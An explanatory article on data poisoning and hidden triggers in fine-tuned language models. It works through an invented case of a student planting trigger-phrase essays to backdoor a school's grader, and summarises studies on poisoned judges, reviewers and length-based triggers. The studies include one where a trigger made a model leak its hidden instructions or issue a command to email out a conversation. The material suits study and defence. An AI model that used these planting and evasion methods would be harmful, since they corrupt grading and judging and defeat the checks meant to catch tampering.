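# Poisoned fine-tuning data and hidden triggers in language models: the student grading example and similar cases

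## The student grading example

A backdoor in a language model is a learned link between a trigger, which can be a phrase or some other feature of the input, and an output that an attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. One way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the model's training examples, which researchers call data poisoning. Essay grading is a useful example because the input is a page or two of prose, the output is a single number, and the motive for controlling that number is obvious.

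Suppose a school fine-tunes a language model to mark essays, using 5,000 essays that its teachers have marked from 0 to 5. The model's marks agree with the teachers' well enough that the school starts using it for coursework.

Then a student borrows a staff login and, without changing the gradebook, adds sixty weak essays to the folder of marked essays. Each has a mark of 5 and contains the phrase "a Tuesday kind of argument". At the end of term, a technician retrains the grader on the whole folder as usual and tests the new version on a few hundred essays that she kept out of the training. The marks are correct. The new grader marks everyone else's essays as the old one did, but it gives a 5 to any essay containing the phrase, even if the essay is only two paragraphs long and about the wrong book.

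The school, the student and the sixty essays in this example are invented. Searches of the web, the news and research preprints on 4 December 2026 found no case of a student poisoning a grader's training data. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a backdoor that works gives nobody a reason to complain.

Some students have changed recorded marks directly. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Ученици хакнаха електронен дневник, завишиха оценките на 7 паралелки* that two teenagers worked out a physics teacher's password by watching her type it. The password spread, and pupils raised their physics grades and deleted their late arrivals across seven classes. The teacher noticed the changes in February 2026, and a check showed that they had been made from outside devices after school hours. In *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation*, Anand describes a student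 whose project wrote full marks into the stored grading files when the instructor ran it. India's national school board had to repair its marking portal after a teenage researcher reported five critical flaws that could have given access to examiners' accounts and perhaps their grades. The board insists that nobody broke in, according to the Daily Tribune's *India probes exam portal after teen hacker flags flaws* (2026).

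Misuse of other people's logins is common in education. Britain's data-protection regulator analysed 215 insider breaches in the sector for the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) and found that students caused 57% of them. Stolen login details were involved in 30% of the breaches, and students were responsible for nearly all of those. In the United States, 808 of the 6,116 school organisations in one security network learned last school year that staff accounts or credentials were circulating on underground markets, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen staff logins are spreading attacks between K-12 school districts* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers steal personal data of millions of California students in massive breach* (2026) reports that someone used one compromised login at ETS, a large testing company that helps run California's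 state tests, to copy student records at various times between May and September 2026. There was no report of altered marks.

The poisoning is the doubtful part of the scenario. Only 5% of the breaches that the ICO examined involved sophisticated techniques, and a student who has a teacher's password can usually change the grade directly. With a backdoor, however, the grade would come from the grader itself, so the gradebook would show no suspicious edit, and the trigger phrase would still work after the school changed the password.

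### The parts of an automated grader

The student changed one of several parts of the grading system. The first part is a base model, a general-purpose language model that a company or research group has trained on a very large amount of text. A school could use it unchanged by pasting in an essay and a marking scheme, but the marks may differ from those its own teachers would give. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports on a test of this kind, with 50 undergraduate bioscience essays and two versions of ChatGPT. The models mostly gave higher average marks than the human markers did. They marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and in one case the gap was 40 marks out of 100. Such a gap is a reason for a school to train a model on its own marked essays, though William Kay, one of the researchers, says that even extensive training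 does not currently make the marks reliable.

Texas offers a real-world parallel to the marked essays, because computers score roughly three-quarters of the written answers in its state tests and its education agency publishes a good deal about the process. The parallel is loose. In the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing, rejects the idea that people are throwing student answers into ChatGPT. But the Texas engine does learn from human marks. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency gathered 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, and that the engine learned from them to give the score a human would have given. Staff also pick out "anchor" responses that show what each score looks like, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions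 and Facts*. Blaze Media's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), a hostile article, says the state had no plans to stop using computer scoring as of October 2026.

In the fictional school, the technician runs the fine-tuning job. The training program feeds the model an essay, compares the mark the model predicts with the mark the teacher gave, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the teacher's mark more likely. It does this for every essay in the folder, usually several times. The program has no access to the teacher's reasons, so a pattern that a student planted changes the weights just as a real one does. The job produces either a new copy of the model or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the school loads on top of the base model.

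The rubric and the prompt are separate from the model's weights. A rubric is the marking scheme. For long written answers, the Texas Education Agency allows up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language conventions. In a grader built on a language model, the rubric usually goes into the prompt, the text that the system sends to the model with each essay. Anyone with access can read the prompt and check whether it has changed, but they can't find a phrase about Tuesdays by reading several billion weights.

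Live grading is then mostly automatic, with people checking some of the scores. The Texas Education Agency has its engine score every response first, then sends at least 25% to human scorers as an ongoing check on the engine. These include a random sample and responses that the engine has flagged, for instance because its confidence was low. The fictional school uses a simpler check, in which a teacher re-reads a handful of essays each week, plus any whose author complains.

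Finally, the corrections go back into training. In its study of the 2024 tests, the Texas Education Agency discusses returning human scores quickly enough to reprogram the engine earlier in the test window. At the school, a teacher who overrules the grader saves the essay and the new mark in the training folder for next term. This sensible practice keeps the grader's marks close to the staff's, but it also means that several people need permission to write to the folder all year. The student's sixty essays entered it the same way as the honest corrections.

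### The terms, applied to the school

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of a model on a smaller set of examples for one task, in this case the 5,000 essays. A *poisoned example* is a training example that somebody has added or altered to teach the model something its owner did not intend. The folder now holds sixty of them, a little over 1% of the total. All sixty have marks they do not deserve, but a poisoned example can also be a good essay that contains the phrase and deserves its 5. Researchers call this *clean-label poisoning* because every label is correct and the attacker has chosen or altered only the text.

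The *trigger* is the Tuesday phrase. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) explain in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that a trigger can also be a writing style or a type of sentence structure. They also note that an innocent user can set off a trigger by accident, which is more likely when the phrase is short and common. People who don't know the secret are less likely to use an odd phrase. The *backdoor* is the link the model has learned from the sixty essays between this phrase and a 5.

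The *attack success rate* is one of two numbers that describe how well a backdoor works. It is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wanted. The school could measure it by taking, say, 200 essays that teachers had given a 2 or less, inserting the trigger phrase into each, and running them through the grader. If 188 get a 5, the rate is 94%. The essays have to be weak because a strong one might get a 5 without the trigger. The rate also has to be compared with that of a grader trained without the tampering, which may give some weak essays a 5 by mistake. Raghuram and colleagues tested a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. After training on data that included 181 tampered reviews, it called 99% of the negative reviews positive when the trigger was at the end. The same training without the tampering gave about 10%, so the backdoor accounts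 for about 89 percentage points.

*Clean accuracy* is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. For the school, this could be the share of ordinary essays on which the grader matches the teacher's mark exactly, or comes within one mark. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, prefer the wider term "clean performance" because accuracy suits only tasks that sort inputs into classes. An attacker needs clean accuracy to stay where it was because, as Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the owner would notice if ordinary performance collapsed. In Khilar's experiments, the working backdoors had success rates near 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%.

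The technician's test at the end of term measured only clean accuracy. She could not have measured the attack success rate without knowing the trigger phrase, which is the main reason a grader is hard to defend.

### Two ways in

A poisoned grader can result from two different security lapses. In the first, an unauthorised person gets into the fine-tuning job itself, meaning the account or program that starts the training, and can then choose the data, alter the training settings, or swap the finished model for another. In the second, an authorised person runs the job correctly on data that somebody has tampered with. The grading scenario is of the second kind, because the attacker used a stolen login to open the folder of essays, and the technician then ran the job without knowing about the tampering.

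Fendley and colleagues similarly distinguish model poisoning, where the attacker changes the training procedure, from data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data using their own procedure. They complain that researchers use the word "poisoning" for both. For a school, the difference determines where the evidence would be. An intruder who ran the training job would leave an unexplained run in the logs. If the intruder tampered with the folder instead, the logs would show only the technician's usual run, and any trace would be in the record of who added which essays.

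An attacker can tamper with training data without stealing a login. Raghuram and colleagues point to outsourced data collection and to crowd workers, any of whom could slip in bad examples. Someone who writes texts but cannot set the labels can do only clean-label poisoning, which generally takes more examples. Students are already in that position if their school trains on their coursework, because they write the essays and the teachers set the marks. The student in the scenario needed an account that could enter marks in order to pair a weak essay with a 5.

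### Early history

The idea is older than essay-grading chatbots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image classifier on road-sign photographs, some of which they had altered with a small sticker and a false label. The classifier mistook more than 90% of stop signs with stickers for speed-limit signs, but its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data, so the usual validation test did not reveal the attack. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) applied the attack to language models that learn many tasks from written instructions, a kind of training that often uses examples from outside users. They trained their models on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each, about the size of the school's folder in total, and spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the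 ten. With 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts as positive when they contained the trigger, "James Bond", compared with 55.6% when the 100 poisoned examples were correctly labelled. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

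## How fine-tuning ties a phrase to a grade

The technician's training program works by reducing one number, the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the mark in the folder. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the objective as a single sum over clean and poisoned examples together. Split in two, it is:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x',\,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,t\big)\Big]$$

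Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and f_θ(x) for the probabilities that the model with those weights gives to the marks 0 to 5 for essay x. D_clean is the set of 5,000 honest essays, each a pair of a text x and a teacher's mark y. D_poison is the set of sixty planted essays, each a pair of a text x′ containing the Tuesday phrase and the mark t that the student wants, a 5. The loss ℓ for one essay is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded mark. "Arg min" means the weights that make the total loss smallest, and θ* stands for those weights.

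Suppose the model starts by giving each of the sixty weak essays a 1.8% chance of a 5. Since the folder records a 5, the loss on each is about 4.0. Raising the chance to 95% would reduce the loss on each to about 0.05 and the total loss by roughly 238. Giving every essay a 5 would reduce the loss on the planted essays by the same amount but increase it far more on the thousands of honest ones. The model therefore achieves the lowest loss by giving a 5 when the phrase is present and leaving the other marks alone, which is what the student wants.

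*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) both multiply the second sum by a number λ, which sets how strongly training favours the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training job can raise λ, but the student can't because the technician's program counts every essay once. The student controls only how many essays to plant and what to put in them.

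### A grader small enough to work by hand

A toy grader makes the arithmetic visible. It decides only whether an essay gets a 5, and it works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a 5 divided by the chance of anything else:

log-odds of a 5 = b + q + w × z

The base b is the same for every essay, and q is higher for better essays. The last term is the trigger weight w times z, where z is 1 if the essay contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Before the student interferes, w is 0.

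A weak essay with b + q = −4 has a 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, chance of a 5. Raising that chance to 95% requires log-odds of 2.9, so w has to reach about 6.9.

At each training step, an essay pushes w by (r − p) × z, where r is 1 if the folder records a 5 and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of a 5 that the grader currently gives. This push is the gradient with its sign reversed. A planted essay starts with a push of 1 − 0.018 = 0.982. The program adds up the pushes from all the essays and multiplies the sum by a small step size, here 0.05. If b and q stay fixed and all sixty planted essays are equally weak, the trigger weight grows like this:

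| Training step | Trigger weight w | Chance of a 5 for the weak essay with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.95 | 26% |
| 2 | 5.17 | 76% |
| 3 | 5.88 | 87% |
| 5 | 6.56 | 93% |
| 7 | 6.95 | 95% |

The growth slows because the push shrinks with the grader's error. The 5,000 honest essays have no effect on w because none of them contains the phrase, so z is 0 and their push is also 0.

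In a full training run b and q would change too, and at first the planted essays would push them up. But as soon as ordinary marks rose too high, the thousands of ordinary essays would push b and q back down. Meanwhile, as w grows, the error on the planted essays disappears, and so does their influence on b and q. The ordinary essays alone then determine b and q, which end up where they would have been without the tampering. This is why the technician's end-of-term test looks normal.

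### Where a real model differs

A language model turns the essay into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of weights. None of these weights is reserved for the Tuesday phrase, so any change that helps with one phrase can affect others.

To measure how much backdoors share, Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of them in models, recorded how each trigger changed the activations, and compared the directions of the two changes on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, pairs of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and pairs of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. All of these backdoors made models answer harmful requests, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity. Still, the result doesn't fit the toy model, where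 a second trigger would have a second, unrelated weight.

A trigger can also draw a language model's attention away from the words that should decide the answer, whereas in the toy model it only outweighs q. Attention is how a language model gives some words of the input more influence than others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) shows a film-review example in which a part of the model that normally attends to "brilliant" attends to the trigger word "entirely" instead.

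Another difference is that z is either 0 or 1 in the toy, while a real model can respond to something close to the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model on reviews in which the trigger was "Give your honest opinion." When they replaced "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere", the attack still worked on more than 99% of short film reviews. When the trigger was "tell me seriously", "earnestly" worked almost as well as "seriously", but "solemnly" cut the success rate from 99% to 16%. So an innocent student who writes "a Wednesday kind of argument" might get a 5, and nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether she would.

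### Wrong labels and correct labels

The student's sixty essays are wrong-label examples, also called dirty-label. Clean-label poisoning uses strong essays that deserve their 5, and it links the phrase to the grade more weakly. In the toy grader, a strong essay with log-odds of +3 already has a 95% chance of a 5, so its push on w is only 0.047, about a twentieth of a weak essay's. After the same seven steps, sixty strong essays would bring w to about 0.7 instead of 6.9, and a weak essay with the phrase would then have a 3.6% chance of a 5.

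Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the same explanation without the algebra. The text of a correctly labelled example already fits its label, so training does less to associate the label with the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues add that in a wrong-label example the other words count against the label, so only the trigger can explain why a review full of words like "boring" and "abysmal" is labelled "positive".

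They found that wrong-label poisoning needed at least 25 times fewer examples for an equal or better success rate. The ratio depends on the experiment. On short film reviews it was about 11, as 17 wrong-label examples did slightly better than the 181 correctly labelled, tampered reviews described earlier. Neither ratio will carry over exactly to essays, but the finding that wrong-label poisoning is more effective is well supported. In Wan and colleagues' "James Bond" experiment, it also worked better when the numbers of examples were equal. *HalluProbe* (2026), which is about models that take images as well as text, also describes clean-label (correctly labelled) backdoors as generally weaker.

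In return, the attack is harder to notice. Kirci and Gursoy point out that somebody inspecting the data can become suspicious of a hateful tweet labelled as harmless. A teacher who found two paragraphs on the wrong book with a 5 beside them would react the same way. When a good essay has a good mark, the only thing she could notice is one odd phrase. *HalluProbe* notes that automatic checks for inconsistent labels also have difficulty detecting such examples.

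The concealment is expensive for a student who can only submit coursework, since every planted essay has to earn its 5.

### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare word. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes triggers as often being rare features of natural text. This may be because a trigger works better when no honest examples contain it. In the toy grader, suppose 300 honest weak essays had also contained the phrase, none of them graded 5. Each would have z = 1 and push w down, and training would settle where the predicted chance of a 5 matches the share of 5s among weak essays with the phrase, which is 60 out of 360, or 17%.

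However, rarity alone doesn't determine how well a trigger works. When Raghuram and colleagues tried single words with correctly labelled examples, "Xylophone", which appeared nowhere in the original training data, succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 94% for "Seriously" and 71% for "Honestly". They don't explain the order, and three words are too few to find a pattern.

A fixed phrase is harder to trigger by accident, because much of the effect can depend on having all of it. In the same experiments, "seriously" alone worked on 21% of short reviews, compared with 99% for the full "tell me seriously". Position also mattered, since a model trained with the phrase at the end of each review responded to it only 35% of the time when it appeared at a random place in the text. Someone who happens to write half of the phrase in an essay, or puts all of it in the wrong paragraph, may well get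 an ordinary grade.

Style and sentence-structure triggers don't depend on particular words. Iwahana and colleagues used Biblical and Shakespearean styles, as well as sentence patterns, including one that opens with a subordinate clause, as in "Although the king is old, he rules." That pattern seems poorly suited to essays because most of them contain a sentence like that, so the folder would already have thousands of honestly graded examples that weaken the link between the pattern and the grade. An unusual style kept up for two pages would appear in fewer of those examples, and it would leave no phrase for a text search to find.

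With a topic trigger, the subject of the input sets off the behaviour. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) examines a method called virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects questions about a topic, such as a politician, and adds an instruction to each, such as "describe this person negatively". After another language model answers them, the attacker deletes the instruction and keeps the original questions with the slanted answers. Whenever the topic comes up, a model trained on these pairs behaves as if the instruction were still there. In ordinary prompt injection, the instruction is in the input and nobody has tampered with the training.

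Das and colleagues found it much easier to make a model negative about a topic than positive. On their scale from 0 (positive) to 1 (negative), the original model scored 0.13. With 5% of the training data poisoned, virtual prompt injection moved its answers about the company OpenAI to 0.51, but no positive attack on any topic got below 0.10. They think positive attacks were harder partly because the model's answers were already fairly positive. That limit would not apply to a grader scoring a weak essay, because the grade would start near the bottom of the scale. However, a topic trigger would be a poor fit for a cheating student, because it would also raise the grade of every classmate who chose the same book. It would suit somebody who wanted essays with a particular opinion to do well.

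### A trigger with no words: MetaBackdoor

All of these triggers are in what the student writes. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, showed that a model can respond to the length of the input alone. They started from the fact that a language model has to track the order of its tokens, the words and pieces of words it processes, to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Information about position is therefore present throughout the model's calculation, and it also carries information about length.

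They tested three versions of the trigger: any input of at least a certain length, any input between two lengths, and any input of one exact length. The main task was sorting news articles by topic. They fine-tuned four small open models on 3,000 clean articles plus 300 articles of the triggering length that were all labeled with the same false topic. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in every version, and two of the models reached 100% in all three. A clean model chose that topic for about 25% of the articles anyway, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 70 to 75 percentage points. Accuracy on other articles barely changed. For Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, it fell from 91.7% to 91.0% with an exact-length trigger.

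With only 90 poisoned articles, about 3% of the training set, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on average, though the rate varied a good deal between runs. That 3% is more than twice the student's share of the school's folder. The attack also worked when Wen and colleagues trained only an adapter.

They then tested whether length was the cause. They gave the Gemma model short articles, well under its threshold of 90 tokens, and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the share of articles given the false topic from 24% to 82%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. Adding blank tokens that the model ignores had no effect. So the model was responding to how far apart the position numbers placed the words.

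The same trigger could produce more than a false label. In one experiment, long inputs made a model reveal its hidden instructions, including instructions it had never seen in training. After Wen and colleagues retrained that model on news sorting, an unrelated task, its accuracy was normal, but long inputs still caused the leak about 40% of the time. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports both the 90 examples and the 40%, but doesn't mention that they come from different attacks. Wen and colleagues don't report how retraining affects a false label planted with 90 examples, which would be closer to a school's situation.

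Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences against the length trigger:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some inputs too short.
- BAIT searches a model for outputs that seem tied to a hidden trigger. It didn't flag the poisoned models.
- STRIP mixes the input with other texts and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked when the extra text, about 60 tokens, carried the input well past the threshold. With the shortest inputs it found almost no difference between the poisoned model and a clean one.

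They don't claim the backdoor is undetectable. A defender who thinks to test length can vary it while keeping the meaning the same and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

That is harder with essays, because a longer essay usually contains more and may deserve a higher mark. If the school's grader had a length threshold, every essay above it would get a 5, including some in the technician's held-out set, so her ordinary accuracy test might catch it. A narrow band of lengths would affect few essays and would probably look like a handful of generous marks. But the student would have to hit the band, and the length is counted in tokens and includes the rubric and the rest of the prompt. A longer rubric next term would therefore change how long the essay had to be. The learned boundary is also blurred, so a few innocent essays of nearly the right length would get a 5 too.

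None of this has been shown with essays. Most of the texts in *MetaBackdoor* were under about 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The texts closest to essay length came from a simulation in which a chatbot produced a command to email out the conversation once it had grown long enough. Only 32 conversations ran over 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, and the chatbot produced the command correctly in 75% of them.

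### Why a grader is an easy target

The school's grader has six possible outputs, and a cheating student wants the top grade. This makes the attack simpler than most of those above. To make a chatbot slant its answers, the poisoned examples have to change whole paragraphs, and the training loss is spread over hundreds of tokens. When a grader prints only a mark, the entire loss from a planted essay falls on a single token, and all sixty essays train the model to output the same grade.

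The results fit this, though they come from different models and measures. The attacks on news topics and film reviews often came close to 100%, while Das and colleagues' negative answers mostly stayed in the lower half of the scale, even with all of the training data poisoned. Raghuram and colleagues expect some of their findings to hold for larger models and other tasks where the answer is one of a few categories. Giving a mark from 0 to 5 is such a task, but an essay is much longer than a film review, so it contains more text besides a single phrase that could affect the mark.

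The short list of outputs also helps the school check for a backdoor, because the technician can start with the essays that received a 5. Someone checking a chatbot may have no idea what the bad output would look like.

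## Experiments that poisoned judges, reviewers and filters

The experiments closest to student grading are on models that score written answers. AI companies often use one language model, called a judge, to score another's answers, because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a judge. The paper's imagined attacker is a company that wants its own model to rank first, but as in student grading, the judge reads a piece of prose and gives it a number.

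### A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 100,000 examples from a public collection. Each example contains an instruction, an answer, a reference answer, a rubric, written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. The five scores are equally common. Training took about five hours on four graphics cards, so the cost would deter few schools or attackers.

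In the main experiments they tampered with 10% of the examples. They tried three triggers: a rare word ("cf"), a writing style and a sentence structure.

To test the judge, the researchers needed answers that contained the trigger, so they trained a second model to include the trigger in everything it wrote and gave that model 80 standard prompts. The answers were poor. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave them an average score between 1.6 and 1.7, and the unpoisoned judge usually gave similar scores. A 5 was therefore unlikely without a backdoor, as it would be for the weak essays in the school example.

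### What the attacker has to control

Tong and colleagues ran three versions of the attack, which differ in how much of the training data the attacker controls.

In the first case, the attacker can write inputs but can't set scores, like someone who posts text on a website hoping a company will collect it. A student who can only hand in coursework is in the same position. The researchers took a random part of the training data and added the trigger only to answers that already had a score of 5, which is called clean-label poisoning.

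In the second, the attacker can also set the scores, as a dishonest annotator could. The researchers added the trigger to a random selection of answers, good and bad, and changed all their scores to 5.

In the third version, the attacker also chooses which examples to tamper with, and the experiment used only answers that had scored below 5. The paper describes this attacker as someone who controls the whole training job and publishes the finished model for others to download. In the experiment, however, this version differs from the second only in how the examples were chosen. The student with the borrowed login is closest to this third version, having picked weak essays and given them all 5s.

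The table shows the results before and after poisoning the judge. "Top scores" is the share of the 80 answers that received a 5.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word: average score | Rare word: top scores | Style: top scores | Sentence structure: top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Inputs and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
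| Inputs, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

When the attacker controlled only the inputs, the attack almost completely failed. The rare word got a 5 for one answer out of 80. The other two triggers got none, and their average scores went down slightly. Once the attacker could set the scores, every trigger produced some 5s. For a school, this means that letting someone enter marks is much more dangerous than letting them submit essays.

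The comparison isn't quite fair to the first version. Only about a fifth of the training answers already had a score of 5, so if the randomly chosen part was 10% of the data, as in the other versions, about 2,000 examples would have contained the trigger instead of 10,000. But wrong labels also worked better in Wan and colleagues' experiment, which used equal numbers of poisoned examples.

The difference between the second and third versions is harder to explain. About a fifth of the answers in the second would already have had a 5, leaving roughly 8,000 wrong scores compared with 10,000 in the third. That gap would make almost no difference in the toy grader, yet the figure for the rare word rose from 25% to 93.8%, while the figure for the style trigger fell from 85% to 62.5%. The attack was more severe in both later versions than in the first, as Tong and colleagues' conclusion that severity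 increases with access would predict, but the style trigger's drop from the second version to the third doesn't fit a steady increase.

They also ran the attack in reverse, with a trigger meant to produce a 1, as someone might do to sabotage a competitor's model. The unpoisoned judge already gave a 1 to between 61% and 81% of the answers, so the attack had less room to raise that share. It rose to between 95% and 100% when the attacker controlled the scores. In a school, the trigger would have to be something the victims would write anyway, such as the title of the book one class was studying.

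### Fewer poisoned examples, other models and other places for the trigger

Tong and colleagues repeated the third version with the rare word, varying the amount of poisoned data. According to the main text, when 1% of the data was poisoned, 81.2% of the answers received a 5 and the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6. The student's share of the school's folder was also close to 1%, but that was sixty examples, compared with 1,000 here.

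The appendix gives 76.3% for what appears to be the same experiment. It also shows that clean accuracy fell from 45% to 22.5%, whereas the main text puts the drop at around 5 points. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges, presents the 1% result as a sign of the attack's stealth. If the appendix is right, the attack wasn't very stealthy, because an ordinary accuracy test would show that the score had halved.

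The appendix also lists success rates of 67.5% with 2% of the data poisoned, which is lower than with 1%, and 95% with 5%. More poison shouldn't make the attack weaker, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference between the 1% and 2% results.

Models other than Mistral also learned the backdoor. When the attacker had full control and poisoned 10% of the data, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B gave 90% of the triggered answers a 5, and Meta's Llama-3-8B did so for 78.8%. Clean accuracy didn't change for either model.

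The trigger also worked outside the answer, producing a 5 in 67.5% of cases when it was in the rubric and in 60% when it was in the instruction. For a school grader, the rubric would be the marking scheme and the instruction would be the essay question, which students don't normally write. Someone who could edit the marking scheme could activate such a backdoor for a whole class, but many unexpected 5s would be easier to notice than one.

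Some judges pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Tong and colleagues poisoned a judge of this kind and had it compare the attacker's answers with those of Gemma, a Google model. When the attacker used the rare word and had full control, the attacker's win rate rose from 22.5% to 95%. In the main text, Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that comparing answers is no safer than scoring them.

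The results in the appendix are more encouraging. The style and sentence-structure triggers failed at every level of access, and the attacker's answers won less often than before. Even the successful attack cut clean accuracy from 78.8% to 53.8%, close to random guessing.

### Doubts about the numbers

Clean accuracy is the weakest part of the study. Tong and colleagues measured how often the 1-to-5 judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini, and did not compare it with human markers. Before any poisoning, the scores matched for only 34 of 80 answers (42.5%). Picking scores at random would match about 20%. A school would have little reason to use a grader that agreed with its teachers this rarely, so the study can't show whether a backdoor would stay hidden in a good grader.

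After poisoning, clean accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 55% across the nine experiments in the table above. With the rare-word trigger and full control, it was 45%, slightly higher than before the attack, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that backdoor. Such a test might well have revealed the sentence-structure trigger with full control, which lowered accuracy to 25%.

The test was also small. It had only 80 answers, so each is worth 1.25 percentage points, and a result of 42.5% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. Tong and colleagues say they averaged the main results over three random seeds, or runs that differ only in their random choices. But every percentage in the main table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, which would rarely happen if they were averages of three different runs.

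The unpoisoned judge's scores give a rough idea of the noise. None of the tampering could have affected this judge, so its average score for answers with the style trigger should be about the same in all three versions of the experiment. The averages were 1.55, 2.38 and 1.77. This variation makes the one-point rise from tampering with inputs alone look unimpressive. It casts little doubt on the jump from 0% to 93.8%, which is far too large to be noise of this kind.

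Another limitation is that all three base models came out in 2023 or 2024 and have at most about 8 billion weights. A school choosing a grader in late 2026 could find much more capable models, which might be either easier or harder to backdoor.

Two searches of research preprints found no later replication on a stronger judge. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 of 863 works in detail and listed only *BadJudge* as an attack on a judge's training data. They favoured leading journals and conferences, and accepted a preprint only if at least one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations. These rules could easily have excluded newer work. For example, their list omits *AutoBackdoor*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model that reviews research papers.

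### A reviewer that answers "strong accept"

Li and colleagues mostly worked on automating the attack. A language model proposes a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, checks whether they look natural and revises the ones that don't. In one test on an 8-billion-weight model, the whole process, including fine-tuning, took about 21 minutes and cost well under a dollar. So writing sixty plausible essays would not be much of an obstacle for a student with a chatbot.

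For the reviewing experiment, the researchers collected 2,247 papers and their reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. One trigger was a single sentence that could appear in an abstract, praising the study as a milestone in its field. The other was a paragraph of similar praise. Either trigger was meant to make the model answer "strong accept" however bad the paper was. The researchers tested the model on 100 papers it hadn't seen in training.

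They tried two training orders. In the first, the model learned to review papers and learned the backdoor at the same time. In the second, it learned from clean reviews first and then had another round of training that included poisoned ones. The second order produced these results with the one-sentence trigger:

| Share of poisoned examples | "Strong accept" when the trigger was present | The same, after further training on new clean reviews |
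|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 56% | 0% |

The longer trigger did no better, reaching 51% at most.

Li and colleagues describe the success rate with the first order as negligible, "below 0.23 even at 50% poisoning". They report ordinary performance as a fraction, so 0.23 probably means 23%, which is not negligible. The first order also produced a worse reviewer. On papers without the trigger, it agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts between 21% and 52% of the time, compared with 65% to 85% for the second order. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to be able to review papers before it can learn a backdoor.

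This could matter to a school, because the technician is using something like the second order if she updates last term's grader with this term's essays, and the first if she goes back to the base model every term and trains it on the whole folder. But the evidence is too weak to base a training schedule on, partly because the descriptions of the first order disagree. According to the main text, it used only poisoned data, but according to the appendix, it mixed clean and poisoned data. The appendix is more likely to be right, because a training set that is 10% poisoned must also contain clean data.

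The best result, 56%, came from poisoning half the data, whereas poisoning 1% was enough for about 80% with the judge in *BadJudge*. Li and colleagues think that a short trigger has less influence when the input is as long as a research paper. If so, a model that grades two-page essays would probably be harder to poison than one that judges chatbot answers, and easier than one that reviews papers.

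Another possible reason is that training was limited to a million tokens in total, which is only about a hundred papers at 10,000 tokens each. The model may not have seen enough poisoned examples to learn the link well.

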